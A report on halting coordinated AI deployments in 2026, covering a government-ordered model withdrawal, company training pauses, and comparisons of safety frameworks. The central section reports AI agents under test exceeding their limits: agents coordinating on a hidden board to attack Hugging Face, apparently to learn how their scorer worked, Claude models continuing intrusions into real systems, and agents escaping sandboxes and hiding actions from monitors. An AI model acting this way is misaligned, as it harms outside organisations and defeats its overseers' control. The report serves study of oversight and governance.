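# Halting a Coordinated AI Deployment When One Participant Breaks the Agreed Limits

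## What a coordinated AI deployment is, and what it means to halt one

A coordinated AI deployment is the release or continued operation of AI models by several organisations that depend on one another and have accepted common or linked limits. A limit may cover what a model can do, how a company trains or releases it, or what customers may use it for. Among the participants, developers train the models, cloud companies rent out access to them, other businesses build them into products, and outside evaluators test them. Halting the deployment means stopping some part of this activity, for one participant or for all of them, because a participant has broken a limit it accepted.

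In 2026 AI companies paused their own training, held back their own models and, in one case, withdrew a model from every customer on the day a government order arrived. But a halt that stops several rival companies because one of them broke the terms has so far only been proposed.

### One model, from developer to user

Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, passed through the whole chain. As the developer, Anthropic trained the model and controls the original copy of the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. It also chooses which safeguards run with the model and who may have access. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced Fable 5 for all its customers, with safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous uses) in place. The same model without those classifiers, called Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of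 customers who already had access to an earlier restricted model.

AWS is a platform, meaning it hosts or resells another company's model and controls the customer accounts and the regions where the model is offered. Channy (2026) wrote on the AWS News Blog that customers could use Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models, from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm, or through the Claude Platform on AWS, across four continents. AWS's documentation page for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, refers customers to licence terms for third-party models. A limit on use can therefore apply to a business that has never dealt directly with the developer.

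The deployer comes next. This is the organisation that uses the model in a product, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. It decides what the product does with the model, which data and tools the model can reach, and whether to switch to a different model. The user, at the end of the chain, controls little beyond the requests they type. Outside evaluators are separate from this chain. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). Evaluators can report what they find, but they ordinarily cannot switch a model off.

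Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that to comply it had to disable both models for every customer, while its other models stayed available. It then asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the AWS notice in Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure Foundry and GitHub Copilot also lost Fable 5, and that sessions already running began to fail.

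The power to stop a model therefore lies upstream, and it works quickly. An ordinary retirement comes with far more notice. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, in the edition for its European cloud, gives an end-of-life date no earlier than June 2027 and a legacy period of at least six months. Platforms can also pass information about a problem upstream. RANE (2026) noted that the government's order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. If so, a platform helped to trigger the withdrawal of a model it was selling.

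Open weights are the exception. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters for download, others can run their own copies, and neither the developer nor the platform can recall them.

### Three arrangements

Fable 5 is an example of a supply chain around one model. The participants do different jobs and are linked by contracts. If the developer stops the model, this affects everyone downstream who depends on the developer's copy.

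In a restricted-access programme, many member organisations receive the same powerful model on condition that they keep to the programme's terms. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is built around Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks. The developer can in principle expel one member from such a programme without removing the others.

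That requires a reliable list of who has access, because a developer cannot suspend a user it does not know about. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. Later that month the group reportedly still had access, and Anthropic was investigating (Fortune, 2026).

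Rival developers can also make common commitments. At the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. These commitments are voluntary, like the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Each company promised to stop only its own models, so if Meta crossed a threshold, the pledge would not oblige Google to do anything.

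For a halt, the most important difference between these arrangements is who can switch off which systems. In a supply chain or a restricted programme, one company can cut off the others. Among rivals, no developer has that power. Each can stop its own models, but it can only ask the others to stop theirs or persuade a government to order them to.

Companies can take part in more than one arrangement at once. Amazon and Microsoft host Anthropic's model, and they also signed the Seoul commitments as companies with their own frontier models. A platform that suspends a developer may therefore be suspending a competitor, which is one reason to put the grounds for suspension in writing beforehand.

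### What can stop, and for whom

"Pausing AI" can mean several different things. A developer can stop training a model, stop using it internally, withhold or withdraw it from the public, or cut off a single customer.

A halt in training does not change the products customers already use. In late November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which he added that no incident had prompted the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) points out that the company meanwhile released two new models on November 9.

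Developers run their strongest models internally before release, increasingly to write code and do research, and a halt on public release does not stop this work. Internal use can also do harm. OpenAI's models were still being tested when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic now has one narrow limit on internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, although work on safety and security may continue.

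OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is a clear example of a halted release. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting honestly on its work, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI had also suspended training of its most powerful models because a different model had exploited a flaw in network settings to reach an outside chatbot, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company made resuming training conditional on fixing that flaw, but the fix would not make GPT-6.1 Astra more honest.

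The smallest halt applies only to particular customers or uses. For instance, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons; everyone else could still use Claude.

Each of these halts can be either a targeted suspension, which stops only the participant in breach, or a collective halt, which stops all participants, including those that kept the limits. Targeted suspension is less disruptive and fairer, but it requires a way to separate the offender from the rest. The government aimed its June order on Fable 5 at foreign nationals, for example, but every customer lost the model, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

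The argument for a collective halt is that a danger found in one model may be present in others like it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) outlines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett based on this idea. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause development of similar models. Investigation and mitigation follow, and work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds. The halt extends to companies that did nothing wrong, but only to their similar models, so its scope would depend heavily on who decides what counts as similar. Versions of the scheme range from purely voluntary pauses to a formal agreement. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor.

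### Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause

The most quoted list of what a joint halt would need comes from Anthropic's June essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without people. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that the world would be better off with the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and they set conditions for a credible pause. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

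A coordinated halt depends mostly on verification. A developer that continues in secret while the others wait could take the lead, so the temptation to cheat is large. Anthropic observes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose inputs. Arms-control treaties have solved comparable problems, but only after decades of building infrastructure and trust. One company could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark expect that this would mostly change who is in the lead.

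Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, finds support for this in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. The letter called for a six-month pause in training and drew tens of thousands of signatures, yet no developer paused. He thinks none could be confident the others would follow. That is plausible, but the companies may simply have disagreed with the letter, and we can't tell which from their inaction.

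Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the essay was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic wrote only that it would expect to pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too, and Tech Trenches called this a pledge that never has to be kept, since one rival will always refuse. The complaint has some force, but it applies to any conditional promise, and an unconditional one would lead to the lone pause that Favaro and Clark think achieves so little.

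Anthropic's leadership does not now favour a full stop either. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing for a slower pace. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued instead that developers should pause research and development as soon as possible, and that governments should use the time to seek an international agreement.

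The conditions are useful even to someone who rejects the pause, because halting a deployment raises the same questions. The parties need an agreed limit and a trigger, the observable event that starts the halt. They need a way to detect that event and the technical means to cut off access or perform a rollback, which replaces the model with an earlier version. Somebody has to decide whether a breach occurred and whom the halt covers. The parties also need a restart condition, which specifies what a participant has to show before work or access resumes.

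Some halts are easier to verify than others. Customers noticed within hours when Fable 5 disappeared. But when Anthropic delayed a training run, nobody outside the company had seen the original start date, as Tech Trenches objected, and nobody outside will see the run begin. Outsiders can check whether a company has halted public release or customer access, but they can't check training or internal use unless one of them works inside the company.

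Judged against this list, the June withdrawal was carried out well, but its terms were poorly defined. Access ended quickly across several platforms. However, the government gave no specific details of its security concern in its letter, so Anthropic's customers had no published trigger to check or restart condition to plan around. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and the public version was available again from July 1.

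### How much of this exists

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of developers stopping a joint rollout because one of them broke its terms. Rival developers agree to joint pledges far more readily than to joint launches, so there have been few joint rollouts to halt.

The closest rival developers have come to a coordinated halt is a pair of pauses in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to disclose a temporary pause in some advanced training. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents involving its own systems. The company was responding to its own failures, and there was no joint trigger or shared decision to resume. Fable 5 comes closer in one respect, because many organisations lost a model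 at the same time, but a government ordered this and the organisations were not acting under terms they had agreed among themselves.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, offers a starting point for shared safety standards. Neither proposal is a working agreement among developers to stop together.

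The lack of a public case is weaker evidence about supply chains than about rivals, because a platform can cut off a customer, or a developer can end a contract, without announcing it. If several leading developers withdrew their models at once, someone would almost certainly notice.

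## What happened in 2026 when developers' systems broke their limits

Most of the pauses of 2026 resulted from one incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work, and the heads of rival companies endorsed a plan to slow down.

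These models broke limits set by their own developers, not limits the developers had agreed on jointly. Each developer expected a model under test to stay inside a closed environment, but the developers had made no commitments to each other about what would happen if one got out. The cases therefore show what companies do when a competitor has a serious failure and they have no agreement on how to respond.

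### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard test of hacking skill. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found each other on a hidden message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that set up the board later handed its work to a successor that had a larger computing budget and assigned jobs to the others. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

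Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21, according to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was going on (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so Hugging Face noticed it first.

The main model behind the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Only a halt on internal testing could therefore have prevented the attack.

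OpenAI let three outside investigators into its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and the third from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on their message board. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

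OpenAI first explained the attack differently. According to its account, as relayed in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models were intent on solving the test and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. The two explanations call for different fixes. A developer can fairly easily keep a set of answers out of reach. But if agents will attack outsiders to find out how they are being scored, the problem could recur in any test or training task that has a score, which includes most of them.

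OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to July 7–13, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. OpenAI's own report covers the whole period in less depth. Wijk also said that the AI models his team used to analyse the records accepted the rogue agents' reasoning too readily. However, the three investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their report is good evidence of how the agents behaved in the week of the attack, but it provides little evidence about why OpenAI failed to stop them in the weeks before.

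### One contractor, four developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, describes three incidents in which Claude reached the internet from a test environment and then gained access to a real organisation's systems.

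All three incidents involved Irregular, an Israeli startup that tests models for developers before release. In a statement quoted in IT-Online's *Claude has also been infiltrating systems* (2026), Anthropic names Irregular as the evaluation partner. Irregular was involved in the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and in an incident at OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face was a separate incident that took place during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations.

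In a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is in an isolated environment and asks it to attack a target there. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reports that a mistake in the settings gave the models internet access. OpenAI's model then broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic attributed its own cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access when it did.

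The mistake only partly explains what happened, because the models reacted to it differently. According to CyberScoop, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed signs of the open internet but reasoned that it must still be in a simulation. Anthropic's newest model, still unreleased, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, describes a fourth intrusion that Anthropic's first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried it out in January. Staff found the transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as severe. All four intrusions occurred in tests built by the same partner.

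Anthropic discovered the fault and told Irregular, and Irregular told Meta about Meta's own incident, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Irregular says that it informed all four developers in late July and that the cases were a single issue, Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, when one developer's model fails, the others are notified and pause similar models. In this case a shared contractor gave that notice within days, but nobody had agreed what the recipients should do in response.

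The public found out much more slowly. Anthropic disclosed its cases on July 30, OpenAI and Meta followed in early August, and Google waited until September 18. Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and Google said so only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU. Irregular could have shortened the wait, since by its own later account it had already told Google by August 7. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson, asked that day whether other clients had been affected, would not go into details.

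A contractor is perhaps the wrong party to rely on for this, since it works for the developers and presumably owes them confidentiality. But Irregular could see, as no single developer could, that the same fault affected several of them. It also ran the test environment, so it could in principle have stopped these tests for every client at once. That is a lot of responsibility for a company with about 35 or 45 employees, depending on the report.

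OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were continuing to work with the contractor, Irregular, and supported its review, according to Globes. By August 7, Irregular was saying it had "no current open issues". There is a reasonable case for keeping it on, because few companies can do this work and the problem had reportedly been dealt with. Irregular was also not solely responsible. Experts quoted by CNBC said monitoring could have revealed the internet connection in time to stop the tests, and the developers could have done some of that monitoring themselves.

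### What the companies stopped, and for how long

According to CyberScoop, Anthropic first halted all its cybersecurity evaluations during the review, then identified the three incidents and notified Irregular and the affected organisations. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents*, maxrave.dev's summary of Anthropic's post, dates the halt to July 23 and the notifications to July 27.

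Anthropic's second halt affected training. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Environments considered safer could stay in use. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the environments are the simulated settings where it does this. It is not clear on what day Anthropic lifted either halt.

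OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, four weeks after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks, it had stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. Its largest planned frontier training run stayed on hold longer, until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's second pause, after the network flaw in September, was broader than the first, covering the internal use of frontier models as well as their training. The pause began on September 20 and OpenAI resumed both on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

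OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of what it did before restarting. It had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings to move between systems and reach the internet. The company repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It said afterwards that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

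This was a better restart test than a promise to be more careful, because OpenAI looked for ways the repair could fail. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided that it had passed. The public did not learn that training had resumed until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, training had been running again for three weeks.

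A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also continued its wider review of its models' activity after the restart, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

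News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came out on September 28. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Training resumed on October 1, but the model appears to have still been unreleased at the end of November.

Anthropic, by contrast, planned its six-week pretraining delay. Amodei said he would extend it beyond January if progress on safety was not good enough by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Anthropic is moving technical staff to this work and setting up new computing systems to guard the weights.

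Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but it has continued to update Mythos and Fable, its most capable models. The effect of the pause therefore depends on what Anthropic counts as a new model rather than an update, and outsiders have no say in that.

Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay holds back more progress than it once would have, but the company could also catch up sooner.

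In all of these cases the company that stopped also chose what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI's eleven-day pause ended when it was satisfied with its defences, and Anthropic's six-week pause will end when it is satisfied with its own. Deciding alone is faster, since nobody had to negotiate before Anthropic switched off its evaluations. But a competitor deciding whether to hold back too would have had very little information.

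### Attempts at a joint response

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They want to be able to slow the research if necessary, but The Decoder points out that they do not call for a stop or a pause. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

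The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior figures from Meta and Google DeepMind, but their published comments suggest that they agreed on little. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good; he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The signatories have not committed their employers to using these mechanisms.

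On September 12, Amodei (2026) put forward a more definite plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI is now speeding up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed him what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by the head of a company, and others may well find the timescale too short. His concern about alignment is better supported, because OpenAI's agents had already attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

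The plan has three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, but it needs its rivals for the second, which is where any joint halt would belong.

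Amodei wrote that under pacing, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He said this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He also ranked possible agreements between governments, from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses to a full pause, which he thought would be the hardest to implement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

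His rivals responded within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 am Eastern time, and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 pm that the frontier needed pacing. At 7 pm Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

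Only Altman made a specific commitment, which was that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators. He said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, and that pacing did not mean stopping. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who opposes a slowdown, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without the government, and said that otherwise their proposal would look like a bid for rules that favoured them. In the following weeks both companies held back some of their own work, but neither made this conditional on what the other did, so they have met Sacks's challenge only in part.

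Other critics worried about who would be in charge. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies from one country would set the standards and the speed for everyone. This objection is especially strong for a joint halt, because companies that can agree to stop together may also be able to decide which smaller competitors have to stop with them.

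In mid-September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). If so, the work began after the Hugging Face incident or not long before it. Lehane compared it to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. The comparison is useful, but airlines cooperate by sharing information about faults, while a regulator usually decides to ground the aircraft. Lehane announced nothing that would oblige one of the three developers to stop if another got into trouble.

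### Did anyone stop because of another company's breach?

The clearest candidate is Anthropic's halt of its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and Anthropic stopped its own tests two days later, if the date of July 23 is right. Anthropic says the disclosure prompted its review, which came before the halt. According to maxrave.dev, Anthropic stopped the tests after identifying transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. The disclosure therefore led to the halt only indirectly, through evidence about Anthropic's own models.

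Under a collective halt, Anthropic would have suspended similar tests on July 21 and then looked for problems. In practice it searched first and took about two days to find its own reason to stop, so the order made little difference. The order might have mattered more at a company that searched slowly or not at all. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, and a developer whose search missed every incident would have seen no reason to stop.

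The other halts were more clearly responses to problems with the developer's own systems. OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own agents, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of that model's behaviour. Anthropic paused its training environments after incidents involving its own systems. Irregular's warning gave the other developers a reason to examine their tests, but it concerned break-ins by their own models. A company that stopped testing when it received the warning would therefore still have been responding to its own breach.

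Amodei said that no security incident had caused Anthropic's November delay. Yet he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and had written that every frontier company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them" (OAI-HF was his abbreviation for the incident). It seems that OpenAI's failure helped change Anthropic's policy, which later led to a delay. That influence took four months, and Anthropic alone chose its form.

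Companies' accounts of their own motives deserve some caution. A developer might prefer to say that its own careful review led it to stop than to admit that a rival's accident had frightened it, and in late July Anthropic had grounds for both explanations. Still, the public record of 2026 contains no halt that a company attributed to a competitor's breach alone. When Anthropic published its findings, it encouraged other developers to do similar reviews but did not ask them to stop testing in the meantime.

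## Writing the limit: triggers, thresholds and commitments that do not match

No developer stopped for a rival's breach in 2026, partly because the developers had no common limit. Each large developer publishes its own safety framework, a policy that links levels of model capability to required safeguards. The frameworks use similar words, but they measure different things against different baselines and attach different consequences, so the same model can exceed one company's limit but not another's.

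### What a limit needs

A company can word its own limit loosely because the people who wrote it will also interpret it, but a limit that several organisations rely on needs a quantity to measure, a test for measuring it, a margin for error and a named consequence. Anthropic has had trouble with the first three even in a policy that binds only itself.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, includes a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy changes that it meant the first. The difference is large because researchers who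 work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers, so progress may not double. Two companies that had agreed to the original wording could therefore have been following different limits.

Anthropic also found it hard to test for an earlier version of this threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing a model's capabilities with its predecessor's is cruder than measuring its effect on research, but two companies are more likely to agree on the result.

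Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale, so that tests would give a warning well before a larger model became dangerous. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It could not confidently predict that far ahead with its techniques, and had relied on observation and rough forecasts.

The same review found that Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Anyone can check a missed deadline, but this one did little harm. If an agreement treated every breach alike, a late test would carry the same penalty as a dangerous model, so the consequences have to vary with the breach. The parties also have to settle those consequences in advance, or they will be negotiating them when one party has the most to lose.

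### Four kinds of limit

Capability thresholds are the most ambitious kind of limit. They specify which capabilities require a developer to act, so they can take effect before anyone is hurt, and they apply however the developer built the model. But a developer often has to train the model to find out whether it crosses the threshold.

Required safeguards are usually tied to a threshold. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises safety classifiers at least as robust as its first set, the "Constitutional Classifiers". For the industry as a whole, it recommends a more general standard, under which each developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A rival cannot easily check the first standard, because it would need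 Anthropic's classifiers for comparison. The second depends on who judges the argument, and Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

The safeguards a company needs can also depend on who else has joined the agreement. For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends protecting the weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another, so joining could save them money.

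Usage rules, which govern what customers do with a model, are the easiest limits to put in a contract, but a powerful customer may refuse them. Anthropic's rules forbid the use of its tools for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until the end of the week to relax them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. A developer that gives way to one customer will find it harder to suspend another for breaking the same rule.

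A waiting period limits when a company may use a model, as with Anthropic's 14-day bar on using a newly trained frontier model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. He argued that even a limited delay prevents companies from immediately using a new model to develop the next generation.

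METR has found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete alone doubles about every four months, as Felstead notes. Fourteen days is a little over a tenth of that time, and 60 to 90 days is between half and three-quarters of it. Progress would continue during the wait because people and older models would keep working.

The parties would have to agree on when a wait starts before they could count the days. Developers often keep adjusting a model after the main training run, so a company could argue about when training had ended. It could use the new model for safety research that also made later models more capable. The wait Amodei wants in law would cover only models that are much more capable, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait.

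The difference between 14 days and 90 days probably reflects competition. American developers are so closely matched that a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. A law would impose the same wait on its American rivals.

### Alaga and Schuett's scheme, step by step

Felstead considers Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme the most developed plan for a coordinated pause. It combines a capability threshold with a halt that spreads from one developer to others. Each step requires the developers to have settled something beforehand.

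1. Before testing for dangerous capabilities, developers need to agree which models count as frontier models and when to test them, because a test just before release comes too late to limit internal use.
2. A model fails by being too good at something dangerous, so the developers need a score that counts as failure and starts the pause. They also need an exception for repairs, which may require more training.
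3. To extend the pause to similar models, the developers need a definition of similarity. It could mean a comparable test score, a comparable amount of computing power or a comparable design, and each definition would stop different companies.
4. During investigation and mitigation, the developers that have paused have a good reason to share what they learn, because they are all waiting for the same answer.
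5. If the developers have not set the safety thresholds for restarting in advance, the company with the most to gain from an early restart will press for easy ones.

The versions of the scheme differ in how firmly they bind developers. In the loosest version, developers face public pressure to pause, but each decides for itself whether to do so. This avoids most of the negotiation, but a developer that wants to continue can decide that its own model is not similar to the one that triggered the pause. A formal agreement would remove that discretion by committing developers to pause, but it would carry greater antitrust risk.

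In the intermediate version, a shared auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses under a separate contract with each developer. This could solve much of the problem of mismatched frameworks, since one organisation would apply the same test to everybody. However, a developer with enough bargaining power might secure a higher threshold or a narrower definition of similarity in its contract, so the auditor would have to insist on the same terms for all its clients. Irregular worked as a tester for four large developers in 2026, but had no known power to make any of them pause.

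### Five frameworks compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. As of December 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. The table covers five leading developers, using Anthropic's 2026 revision and, for the other four, the versions in force when METR made its comparison.

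| Developer | Threshold | Consequence | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, carry out high-stakes sabotage or automate research | Planned safeguards and public risk reports; pausing is optional | Commits to its industry-wide recommendations only when confident that other relevant developers are following them |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | High: sufficient safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development as well | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |
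| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment | Mitigations, with conditions for halting deployment and development | Unclear |
| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological threat scenarios that a model would "uniquely" enable | Stops development if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Rivals' models may affect what counts as "uniquely" enabled |
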